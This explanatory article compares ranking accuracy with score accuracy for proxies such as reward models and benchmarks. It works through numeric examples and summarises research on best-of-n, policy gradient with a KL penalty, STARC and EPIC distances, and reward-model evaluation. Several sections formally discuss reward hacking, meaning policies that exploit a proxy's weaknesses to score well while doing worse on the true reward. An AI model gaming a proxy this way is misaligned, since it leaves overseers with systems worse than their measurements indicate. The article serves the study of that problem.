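# Should a Proxy Be Judged by How Well It Ranks or by How Accurate Its Scores Are?

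## What is the difference between ranking well and scoring accurately?

A proxy is a score that people measure in place of one they cannot measure easily or at all. An exam mark stands in for knowledge, and a credit rating stands in for the chance that a borrower will repay. The quantity that the proxy stands in for is the true score, and the things that the proxy compares are the candidates. People who build AI systems rely on proxies at almost every step, because the qualities they want, such as helpful answers or good work on a task nobody has tried yet, can seldom be measured directly.

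A proxy ranks well if it puts the candidates in the right order, and it scores accurately if its scores are close to the true ones. A proxy that does one often does the other, so it is easy to test for one and assume the other.

### Three kinds of proxy

A reward model is a model trained on preference judgements to give a number to an answer to a prompt. It is a central part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training a language model towards what people prefer. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, since comparing two answers is usually easier than writing an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual construction: developers take an existing language model, remove its final layer and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula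 from 1952, connects that number to the annotators' choices. If r(y) and r(z) are the scores of two answers y and z, then

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(y) − r(z)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt therefore changes no probabilities, so preference data can identify only score differences, as Liu and colleagues point out. A two-point lead still means a stronger preference than a one-point lead, so the scores give more information than a ranking, but their scale has no fixed zero. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) goes further and treats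 getting the order right as the goal, which allows training methods whose scores do not translate into correct probabilities.

Developers use a finished reward model in two main ways. The simpler is best-of-n, in which they draw n answers to a prompt from the language model, score each with the reward model and keep the highest-scoring one. Because the language model does not change, *RewardBench 2* (2025) classes best-of-n as a way of using more computation when answering.

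Policy gradient does change the language model, which is treated as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs. The training procedure samples answers from the policy and compares each answer's reward with the policy's current average. It then raises the probability of answers that scored above the average and lowers the probability of those that scored below it. In the simplest setting that *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses, the push on an answer is its probability multiplied by its reward's distance from the average, so an answer 10 points above the average gets twice the push of an equally likely answer 5 points above it. Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, because a policy that drifts too far may exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

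A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for marking the results. The candidates here are whole models, and the share of tasks a model gets right stands in for its ability on tasks outside the benchmark. Some leaderboards use votes instead. On Chatbot Arena, people compare responses from two models and pick the better one. *Low Rank for Rank* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) models such votes with the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each model a score on each kind of task. The arithmetic is the same as for a reward model, except that the scores are for models instead of answers.

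The third case is a small training run that stands in for a large one. A developer with several possible training datasets can rarely afford to train a full-sized model on each, so they train a small model on each and use the dataset that gives the best result for the full run. They hope the same dataset will also be best at large scale, but they don't expect the small model's score to match the large one's.

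A similar problem comes up in robot control, where trying out a policy can be expensive or dangerous. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) trained 256 policies for each of a range of simulated tasks, varying the algorithm and its settings, and then tried to choose among them using only logged data. They distinguish choosing a policy from policy evaluation, which aims to estimate precisely how good a policy is. The main goal in choosing is to find the best policy in the set, or one close to it.

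### Four measures

Write t₁, t₂ and so on for the true scores of n candidates, and p₁, p₂ and so on for their proxy scores. Absolute error is the average distance between the two:

absolute error = (|p₁ − t₁| + |p₂ − t₂| + … + |pₙ − tₙ|) / n

Measures of order ignore these distances and look at pairs of candidates, of which there are n(n − 1)/2. A pair is right if the candidate with the higher true score also has the higher proxy score, and wrong if it has the lower one. Leaving ties aside,

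pairwise accuracy = right pairs / all pairs

Kendall's tau = (right pairs − wrong pairs) / all pairs = 2 × pairwise accuracy − 1

Tau is 1 for a perfect order and −1 for a completely reversed one. A random order has an expected tau of 0, which corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 50%. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes pairwise accuracy as the main measure for reward models. Pairwise accuracy is practical because it requires only a judgement of which candidate in each pair is better, whereas absolute error requires the true scores.

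Regret measures consequences. It is the true score that someone loses by acting on the proxy instead of on the true score. When the action is to take the top candidate,

regret = highest true score − true score of the candidate with the highest proxy score

Paine and colleagues also use a less strict version, regret@k, for someone who can try the k candidates the proxy ranks highest. It is the gap between the best candidate in the whole set and the best among those k.

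### Five candidates and three proxies

Suppose five candidates, numbered from best to worst, have true scores of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50, and we have three proxies to choose from.

| | Scores of candidates 1 to 5 | Absolute error | Pairwise accuracy | Kendall's tau | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Proxy A | 70, 60, 50, 40, 30 | 20 | 100% | 1 | 0 |
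| Proxy B | 84, 85, 70, 60, 50 | 2.2 | 90% | 0.8 | 10 |
| Proxy C | 90, 80, 70, 50, 60 | 4 | 90% | 0.8 | 0 |

Proxy B has the smallest error of the three, about a ninth of Proxy A's, but it leads to the worst choice. Candidate 1 is truly 10 points better than candidate 2, but Proxy B scores candidate 1 six points too low and candidate 2 five points too high, which puts candidate 2 one point ahead. Proxy A's scores are all off by 20 points in the same direction, so its errors cancel when two candidates are compared. Errors can spoil a choice only when they differ between candidates.

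Paine and colleagues found that the value estimates from training were too high for nearly all of their policies. A uniform excess would not have changed the ranking, but the excess was largest for one of the three training algorithms. On tasks with a simulated humanoid, that algorithm appeared to produce the best policy when it had actually produced the worst.

Two proxies can have the same error even though one leads to the right choice and the other to the wrong one. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023), a survey of methods that train predictors on the quality of the resulting decisions, gives an example with two items worth 2.5 and 3 and room for only one. Predictions of 1.5 and 3 lead to the right item, while predictions of 2.5 and 2 have the same squared error but lead to the wrong item, at a regret of 0.5. Predictions of 1.5 and 4 have twice that squared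 error and still lead to the right item.

Training for accuracy can produce such cases. The tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of a driver choosing between two routes, one with a fixed cost of 1 and one whose cost varies with a measured condition x, such as the weather. The straight line that best fits the cost data puts the point for switching routes at x = 4, when it should be near 1. A line that fits the data much less well puts it in about the right place. Most of the data lie far from the switching point, where the better route is already obvious, and a fit that minimises overall error gives them as much weight as the few observations near that point, where errors can change the choice of route.

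Proxies B and C show that tau has a weakness too. Both have a tau of 0.8, because each puts one pair out of ten in the wrong order. But choosing with Proxy B loses 10 points and choosing with Proxy C loses none, because B's wrong pair is at the top, where the choice is made, and C's is at the bottom. Tau gives every pair the same weight and ignores how far apart the two candidates' true scores are. If candidate 2's true score were 89, picking it would lose 1 point, and if it were 72, the loss would be 18. Tau would still be 0.8 in both cases, as long as the proxy's order stayed the same.

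Regret depends on the decision being made. Someone who wants to discard the weakest candidate would do well with Proxy B but badly with Proxy C, because they would discard a candidate worth 60 and keep one worth 50. Someone who can try two candidates before settling on one loses nothing with Proxy B, since its top two include candidate 1, so its regret@2 is 0.

### How far one test vouches for the other

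Sufficiently accurate scores guarantee a correct ranking. Let g be the smallest gap between any two true scores, and suppose that every proxy score differs from its true score by less than g/2. In any pair of candidates, the better one's true score is at least g higher. The proxy lowers that score by less than g/2 and raises the other by less than g/2, so the better candidate still scores higher.

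In the example g is 10, so the order cannot change as long as every error is below 5 points. Scores of 86, 84, 66, 64 and 46 are alternately 4 points too low and 4 points too high. They keep the candidates in the right order, although candidate 1's lead over candidate 2 shrinks from 10 points to 2. If the errors grow to 6 points in the same pattern, the scores become 84, 86, 64, 66 and 44, and two pairs are reversed.

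The condition applies to the largest error, and a low average cannot replace it. Proxy B's average error of 2.2 is well under 5, but an average guarantees the order only if it is below g divided by the number of candidates, which is 2 points here. Two errors that add up to the gap can make a pair tie, even if every other score is exact. Li and colleagues address this problem on leaderboards. Their first-stage estimate is accurate on average over all models and tasks, but one badly estimated score near a cutoff can still change which models make the top K. They therefore add a second stage that limits the error of every score, which lets them prove a half-gap guarantee for the top K. If the gap between the models in places K and K + 1 is more than twice the largest error, the top K are the right models, though possibly in the wrong order.

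For someone who wants only the best candidate, then, the gap that matters is the one between first and second place. *Top-K Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016) similarly finds that the candidates on either side of the cutoff cannot be separated unless the gap between them exceeds the combined error of their two scores. This applies to errors that could go in either direction; errors that all candidates share don't change the ranking, as Proxy A shows.

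The guarantee is hard to use in practice. Nobody knows the true gaps when the true scores are unavailable, and the gaps shrink as the number of candidates grows. A hundred candidates with true scores between 50 and 90 must include two that are no more than about 0.4 apart, so the guarantee would require every error to stay below roughly 0.2.

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) shows that reducing a reward model's mean squared error, the average of its squared errors, also reduces an upper bound on its misordering of pairs. But actual misordering can be below that bound, so a proxy with a high mean squared error may still order every pair correctly. Proxy A's mean squared error is 400 and Proxy B's is 12.2, yet only Proxy B misorders a pair.

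A perfect ranking, however, puts no limit on the error in the scores. Scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 would rank the five candidates perfectly, and so would Proxy A's scores with a million added to each. Any rule that keeps the scores in the same order leaves tau at 1, however far it moves them from the true values. Such a rule can also remove error. Someone who learns that Proxy A scores every candidate 20 points too low can add 20 and get the true scores exactly, but no order-preserving rule can correct the order of Proxy B's first two candidates.

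Shang and colleagues name ranking accuracy and mean squared error as standard measures of a proxy reward, but the two measures favor opposite choices between Proxy A and Proxy B. Which uses of a proxy depend only on the order of its scores, and which need the scores themselves to be accurate? When developers train a policy on a reward model, or pick a model or dataset by its score, which measure better predicts how much true score they could lose?

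## When is the order of the candidates all that matters?

The order is all that matters when people use a proxy only to compare candidates and choose among them. The order is not enough when they average the scores, and training a policy always involves an average.

### Choosing from a list

An increasing transformation of the proxy's scores, such as cubing each one, keeps the candidates in the same order. The top candidate and the top k stay the same, so someone who chooses by the proxy makes the same choice and has the same regret.

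Best-of-n is a choice of this kind, and Razin and colleagues give a short proof that no reward model does better at it than one with a perfect ranking. Draw n answers to a prompt, y₁ to yₙ, with true rewards t(y₁) to t(yₙ). If the reward model ranks perfectly, the answer it scores highest is also the truly best of the n, so the true reward of the chosen answer is

max(t(y₁), …, t(yₙ))

Any other reward model must choose from the same n answers, so it can match this figure but never exceed it. That holds for every draw, and therefore for the average over all draws. The proof doesn't depend on the size of the scores, but it does require that the reward model never give the same score to two answers when one is better, because best-of-n could then return the worse one.

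Best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, so a reward model doesn't need to rank answers across prompts. Its scores could all be near 90 for poems and near 10 for code, and best-of-n would still return the best poem and the best code.

A proxy can pick the best candidate even if it ranks the others wrongly, so a correct pick can hide a fault. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C, which its user prefers in that order. If the agent has learned a reward that ranks them A, C, B, it still goes to A, and anyone watching would conclude that the reward is right. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. The order below first place therefore matters to anyone who will reuse the proxy on a different set of candidates.

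### Comparing averages

When the candidates are policies, developers usually judge each one by the average reward of its outputs. A proxy that orders all the outputs correctly can still order the policies wrongly.

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs:

| | Worst output | Middle output | Best output |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

The proxy ranks the outputs perfectly, with a Kendall's tau of 1. Suppose one policy always gives the middle output, and another gives the worst output half the time and the best output the other half. Their true averages are 0.6 and 0.5, so the first policy is better. Their proxy averages are 0.1 and 0.5, so someone relying on the proxy would choose the second.

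Many mixtures besides an even split cause this error. A policy that gives the best output with probability q, and the worst output otherwise, averages q under both rewards. Its true average is lower than the steady policy's when q is below 0.6, but its proxy average is higher when q is above 0.1, so the proxy gives the wrong comparison for every q between 0.1 and 0.6. When q is just above 0.1, choosing by the proxy loses almost 0.5 in true reward, half the distance between the worst output and the best. The same proxy would cause no regret in best-of-n.

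To order every pair of policies correctly, the proxy must rate the steady policy and the mixture equally at q = 0.6, as the true reward does. This requires the proxy reward of the middle output to be exactly 0.6. If it were a little lower, mixtures with q just under 0.6 would wrongly rank above the steady policy, and if it were a little higher, mixtures with q just over 0.6 would wrongly rank below it.

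The argument works for any three outputs. Call their true rewards t₁ < t₂ < t₃ and their proxy rewards p₁, p₂ and p₃. The balance tips at

q = (t₂ − t₁) / (t₃ − t₁)

and the proxy agrees only if p₂ = (1 − q)p₁ + q·p₃. Substituting for q gives

p₂ = p₁ + a(t₂ − t₁), where a = (p₃ − p₁) / (t₃ − t₁)

If t₁ and t₃ are the lowest and highest true rewards for the prompt, the same a applies to every output in between. The proxy reward must therefore be a positive linear transformation of the true reward (a positive multiple of it plus a constant), whereas best-of-n allows any increasing transformation. The requirement is stricter here because developers judge policies by their average reward. If they used the median instead, any increasing transformation would leave the order of the policies unchanged.

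The constant can differ between prompts. Every policy answers every prompt, so adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt raises every policy's average equally. The multiple, however, must be the same for every prompt. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and one policy improves on the starting policy by 0.4 on the first prompt only, while another improves on it by 0.3 on the second only. Their overall improvements are 0.2 and 0.15. A proxy that doubles all rewards for the second prompt changes these to 0.2 and 0.3, so the worse policy scores higher. The multiple also matters when developers add several rewards together.

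The constant that the Bradley-Terry formula leaves open for each prompt is therefore harmless, but the multiple may not be. If annotators are more consistent about code than about poems, the same true gap will produce a larger score gap for code, so the multiple will vary by prompt.

Absolute error counts these harmless constants as errors. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) removes them by subtracting each prompt's average from both the proxy reward and the true reward, and shows that the remaining squared error limits the regret if the data cover the relevant answers well enough. The paper also compares training a reward model to fit each numerical rating with training it to fit the difference between the ratings of two answers to the same prompt. Fitting differences cancels the constants, which removes one source of error, but in linear models it can make the estimates noisier,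 so neither method is always better.

### Training with a penalty

From its first step, policy gradient compares each output's reward with the average. If the policy starts by giving the three outputs equal probability, the average true reward is 0.53. The middle output's true reward is 0.6, which is above average, so training on the true reward raises its probability. The average proxy reward is 0.37 and the middle output's is 0.1, so training on the proxy lowers that output's probability.

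If training had no penalty and continued until it could improve the policy no further, it would end with the best output every time under either reward. For that end point the right order is enough, although training may take a very long time to get there even under a perfect ranking. With the usual penalty for leaving the starting policy, however, the best policy is a mixture. The objective, as Razin and colleagues write it, is

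average reward − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as their probabilities move apart. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this objective gives each output y, with reward r(y), a probability proportional to

starting probability of y × e^(r(y)/β)

Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies all these quantities by the same factor, which cancels when they are scaled to add up to 1, but other changes to the rewards do not cancel. The table shows the best policies for four training rewards when β is 0.5 and the three outputs start with equal probability. Its last three columns measure every policy by the true reward.

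| Rewards used in training | Probability of worst, middle and best output | Average true reward | Penalty | Penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: 0, 0.6, 1 | 8.5%, 28.4%, 63.1% | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| Proxy: 0, 0.1, 1 | 10.4%, 12.7%, 76.9% | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Another proxy: 0, 0.9, 1 | 6.9%, 41.9%, 51.2% | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| True, doubled: 0, 1.2, 2 | 1.5%, 16.5%, 82.0% | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.63 |

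All four rewards put the outputs in the same order, but they lead to four different policies, and only the true reward gives the highest penalised objective. The original proxy produces a higher average true reward than the true reward itself (0.85 against 0.80) because it moves the policy further from its starting point than the penalty was meant to allow. Developers could get the same 0.85 from the true reward by lowering β to about 0.39, and the policy would then diverge from its start about 15% less than under the proxy. A proxy with the right order can also move the policy less than intended, as in the third row.

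The last row shows that even multiplying the reward by a positive number can now change the policy. Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β, so the policy moves too far. Developers can correct for this by doubling β, but only if the multiple is the same for every prompt. If it varies, some prompts get a weaker penalty than others, and no single β can correct this.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the candidates, so none of this affects it. With any of the four rewards, best-of-4 from the same starting policy returns the best output 80% of the time, the middle one 19% and the worst 1%.

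### Tasks with many steps

A robot crossing a room takes many actions and may receive a reward after each. The value of its policy is the expected total reward, where rewards are usually discounted by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step that passes, so that later rewards count for less. This value is still an average, so an increasing transformation of the rewards can change the order of the policies. But with many steps there are more ways to change a reward function without changing that order.

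Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that two reward functions order all policies alike if and only if a combination of three changes turns one into the other. Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. These additions cancel over a whole run, except for the −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can affect. Redistribution moves reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the average. For example, if two next states are equally likely, rewards of 2 and 0 have the same average as rewards of 1 and 1.

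Skalse and Abate note that when the objective includes a bonus for keeping the policy random, only shaping and redistribution leave the optimal policy unchanged, and scaling no longer does. This bonus has the same effect as the penalty above with a uniform starting policy.

A designer might not need a proxy to give exactly the same order as the true reward, as long as it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some policy has a higher proxy value than another but a lower true value. Otherwise, they call the two rewards unhackable. An unhackable proxy may still rate two policies equal when one is truly better.

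They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although their true values are 1 and 2. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot cleans each room either always or never. A proxy that ignores differences in value between rooms can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values them equally never reverses the order of two plans. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the other two rooms, but the same proxy ranks it lower.

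Even the safe example stops being safe if the robot can act randomly. Suppose one plan is to clean the kitchen every day and the attic nine days out of ten, and another is to clean only the attic, every day. The proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom ranks the second plan higher, 1 to 0.9, although the first has the higher true value, 1.9 to 1.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that this always happens. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. For policies that use a coin toss at the start to pick one of two plans and then follow it throughout, the proof is close to the argument with q above. For policies that choose afresh at each step, the proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action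 in each state. Each reward therefore has a direction in which its value rises fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change to the policy raises the proxy value and lowers the true value.

Discarding the policies that score badly on the proxy doesn't help, because small changes in every direction are still possible among those that remain. Allowing only nearly deterministic policies doesn't help either. But the result does not apply to a finite list of policies. If we gradually change the true reward towards one that reverses some pair of policies, two policies must tie before any pair reverses. The reward at that point is an unhackable proxy that orders the policies differently from the true reward. Paine and colleagues had a finite list when they chose among 256 trained policies, but a training algorithm that can adjust probabilities by any small amount is not limited to one.

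*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this finite-list result, which holds only if the list contains more than mixtures of two policies. If the list consists of a good policy, a bad one and a coin toss between them, the coin toss always has a value halfway between the other two, so any reward that distinguishes them gives either the true order or its exact reverse. The paper also extends the theory to world models, which are learned simulators that an agent uses for planning. It defines a simulator as safe if the simulator never reverses the true order of two policies, and proves that reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. Even for a short list of policies, there is no general guarantee that an imperfect but safe simulator exists.

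Unhackability is a demanding standard because a single reversed pair of policies violates it, however small the difference between them and however unlikely training is to reach either one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and suggest counting only reversals that lower the true reward by more than some minimum. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects the standard as too restrictive to define a reasonable proxy. Under its looser definition, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than a reference policy.

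The proxy with rewards of 0, 0.1 and 1 passes the looser test. Its correlation with the true reward is 0.85 when the three outputs are equally likely, and the policy that maximises it always gives the best output. It fails the stricter test because of the mixtures between q = 0.1 and q = 0.6. The looser test suits a developer who expects to reach the proxy's optimum, and the stricter one suits a developer who may stop optimising at any point before that.

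### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Learned rewards will almost never order all policies correctly, so it would help to know how far they are from doing so. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that the distance between two reward functions, treated as lists of numbers, can mislead in both directions. The rewards 0, 0.6, 1 and 0, 60, 100 are more than 100 apart, but they order all policies alike. The rewards 0, 0.006, 0.01 and 0, −0.006, −0.01 are only about 0.02 apart, but they order all policies oppositely.

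STARC, short for standardised reward comparison, is a family of distances that avoid this by removing irrelevant differences before measuring. The simplest version, which Skalse and Abate use, has three steps:

1. Consider all the rewards that shaping and redistribution can produce from the given one, and take the one whose list of numbers has the smallest length (the square root of the sum of squares).
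2. Divide that reward by its length, which removes differences of scale. If the length is zero, leave it as it is.
3. Do the same for the other reward, measure the distance between the two results and halve it.

The result is between 0 and 1. It is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, because the first two steps remove shaping, redistribution and positive scaling, which are the only changes that preserve the order.

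With three outputs and a single step, the first part of the STARC calculation is just subtracting the average. The true rewards become −0.53, 0.07 and 0.47, and the proxy rewards become −0.37, −0.27 and 0.63. Dividing each vector by its length gives −0.75, 0.09 and 0.66 for the true reward and −0.47, −0.34 and 0.81 for the proxy. Half the distance between these vectors is 0.27. Tau for the three outputs is 1, the highest possible value, so the STARC distance detects a fault that tau cannot.

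The distance also limits regret from both sides. Suppose the value of policy B under the proxy is at least as high as that of policy A. The true value lost by moving from A to B is then at most

U × (highest true value of any policy − lowest true value) × STARC distance

where U is a constant that depends on the environment but not on the two rewards. There is also a constant L, greater than zero, such that for some pair of policies the loss is at least the same expression with L in place of U. A small distance therefore rules out a large loss, and a large distance means that a large loss is possible. Geometrically, each standardised reward is an arrow, and the worst possible loss grows with the angle between the arrows. In the example the angle is about 31 degrees and the worst loss is 0.5, half the true range.

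Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also prove that any other distance with both guarantees differs from a STARC distance by at most a constant factor. But both guarantees concern the worst pair of policies, so they do not determine how much a particular training run will lose.

Gleave and colleagues proposed an earlier distance, EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison). It removes shaping by averaging over a chosen distribution of states and actions, then calculates √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two resulting rewards. In the example, the EPIC distance is also 0.27, because the two methods give the same result when there is only one step. Over many steps they differ. EPIC does not remove redistribution, so it can give a positive distance between rewards that order all policies the same way.

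EPIC limits regret only from above. If a policy is optimal for the proxy, its true regret is at most

16K × (length of the true reward) × EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

where K is smaller the better the chosen distribution covers the situations that the optimal policies meet. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues object to the use of the reward's length here. Much of a reward may lie beyond the influence of any policy, and the limit can then be larger than the whole gap between the best policy and the worst.

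Unlike STARC distances, which apply to one environment at a time, EPIC makes no use of how the environment responds to actions, so its upper limit on regret can cover environments that the developer has never tried. No distance could give a lower limit on regret for every environment, as Gleave and colleagues explain, because in an environment where actions have no effect, all policies do equally well, however different the rewards are. Ignoring the environment also has a drawback. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that EPIC's averages include situations outside a learned reward's training data, where the reward may be inaccurate.

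Skalse, Motwani and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with the regret of optimal policies was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. Changing how the STARC distance measures length raised its correlation to 0.873.

In larger environments, developers have to estimate the distance from samples. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared the true reward with four others, on a scale where 2 means complete opposition. They estimated a distance of 0.90 for a shaped version of the true reward, 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the true reward's negative. They expected this order, but the distance to the shaped version should have been zero. A developer could use these estimates to pick the best of the four rewards, but not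 to work out how much true reward they might lose by using it.

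## Does a reward model that ranks better produce a better policy?

A reward model that ranks better usually produces a better policy, but ranking accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n better than the results of training. Researchers study this by measuring the pairwise accuracy of several reward models, using each to produce a policy, and checking whether the more accurate reward models produced better policies. Best-of-n counts as producing a policy here because it changes how likely each answer is.

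### An early reversal

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) replaced the human annotators in reinforcement learning from human feedback with a language model, which they used to compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They tried two labelling prompts. In the basic prompt, they only asked which summary was better. In the detailed prompt, they defined a good summary and told the model to explain its reasoning before choosing.

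The reward model from the basic prompt was more accurate on held-out human judgements than the one from the detailed prompt (77.9% against 74.2%). But human evaluators preferred the summaries from the detailed prompt's policy to those from the basic prompt's policy 59% of the time, or 55% after an adjustment for length.

The detailed prompt's labels agreed with human judgements 78.0% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the basic prompt's. The better policy therefore came from the more accurate labels but the less accurate reward model. With only two policies, this could easily be luck, because a coin toss would also pick the better one half the time.

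The same paper more broadly compares reward models trained on human labels with those trained on AI labels. The human-label models were more accurate on all three tasks: 79.3% against 74.2% for summaries, 76.0% against 67.8% for helpful dialogue, and 72.1% against 69.7% for harmless dialogue. Yet evaluators had no clear preference between the resulting policies on the first two tasks, and on the third they judged 88% of the AI-label policy's answers harmless, against 76% for the human-label policy. But the accuracy test favoured the human-label reward models, because its judgements came from the same datasets as their training labels.

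### Ten reward models that take turns as the truth

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger test in which the researchers could calculate the true reward. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 105,000 preference pairs, reversing a different share of the labels for each. They then used each reward model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairings.

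They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning, with about 3,000 prompts that each have a better and a worse answer. They then optimised the same Llama model against each reward model in two ways. The first was best-of-n with 1,280 answers per prompt, and the second was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used policy gradient method, run without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

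Their measure of success is the share of the possible improvement that the proxy delivers:

(true reward after optimising the proxy − true reward at the start) / (true reward after optimising the true reward − true reward at the start)

Suppose optimising the true reward would raise the policy's average true reward from 2 to 6, and optimising the proxy raises it to 5. Optimising the proxy then achieves 3/4 of the improvement that optimising the true reward would.

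The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. (Spearman correlation, like Kendall's tau, compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical.) Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak because reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different policies. They think the correlation is lower for PPO because PPO is less stable and less local than best-of-n.

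Someone choosing one reward model may care less about the whole order than about whether the most accurate model gives the best policy. Wen and colleagues measure this with the mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when that model's policy ranks first, 1/2 when second, 1/3 when third, and so on. The mean was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO. A random pick from nine policies would average about 0.31, so accuracy helps, but the most accurate reward model often fails to produce the best policy.

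These figures are not very stable. Wen and colleagues repeated PPO with the same reward models and several strengths of penalty. Without a penalty, the Spearman correlation was 0.48, compared with 0.61 in the main experiment. It rose to 0.67 with β at 0.05 and was 0.63 at 0.10. The mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.52 to 0.38, so with the penalty, accuracy predicted the overall order of the policies better but was less useful for identifying the best one. Since the two experiments differed by 0.13 without a penalty, differences of about 0.1 in these results may not mean much.

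The design also limits how far the results extend, because randomly reversing labels creates random noise, whereas a real reward model may have systematic faults, such as favouring long answers. Wen and colleagues also tested reward models that differed in other ways, but only for best-of-n. Accuracy was a much worse predictor when the reward models differed in how much of the training data they were trained on than when they differed in the size of the underlying model, possibly because the models trained on different amounts of data were so alike.

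### Choosing the test pairs

How informative accuracy is depends on the pairs used to measure it. For best-of-n on maths prompts, accuracy on maths pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome, while accuracy on other kinds of pairs had correlations between 0.24 and 0.34. Under PPO, accuracy on maths pairs had a correlation of only 0.15 with the outcome on maths prompts, lower than the 0.31 for accuracy on safety pairs. Best-of-n handles each prompt separately, but PPO trains a single model on all the prompts, so training on one kind of prompt can affect the answers to another.

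Rewording the test prompts had a similar effect. The more of the prompts Wen and colleagues paraphrased with GPT-4o, the worse accuracy predicted the quality of the policy trained with PPO. The correlation changed less for best-of-n.

Test pairs from the model about to be optimised gave a correlation of 0.64 for best-of-n, lower than the 0.75 from RewardBench's original answers, which came from many models. For PPO, their correlation was slightly higher, at 0.65 compared with 0.61.

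The quality of the two answers in a pair mattered more than which model wrote them. Wen and colleagues sorted many answers to each prompt by true reward and built test sets from different parts of the list. The most informative pairs compared a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good answer with a middling one for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO changes the policy more aggressively, so it produces answers from the top of the list, and the reward model's judgement of those answers matters most.

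Testing with more answers per prompt also helped a little. Using five answers instead of two (ten pairs per prompt instead of one) raised the correlation from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. For a fixed total number of answers, more answers per prompt were generally better than more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. The case for more answers per prompt is weaker when human comparisons are the main cost, because annotators need several comparisons to sort five answers. When the number of simulated, error-prone comparisons was fixed, extra answers per prompt still helped for best-of-n but did not significantly help for PPO.

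### Which measure predicts the policy?

Wen and colleagues had five scored answers per prompt, so they could compare pairwise accuracy with other measures. The table shows how well each measure predicted the outcome, again using Spearman correlation.

| Measure of the reward model | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Pearson correlation with the true reward | 0.663 | 0.685 |
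| Pairwise accuracy, five answers per prompt | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| True reward gained in best-of-5 | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| Pairwise accuracy, two answers per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

The first four measures are almost equally good, and calibration error is nearly useless. This doesn't clearly favor ranking over accurate scores, because calibration error doesn't measure the average distance between the proxy reward and the true reward.

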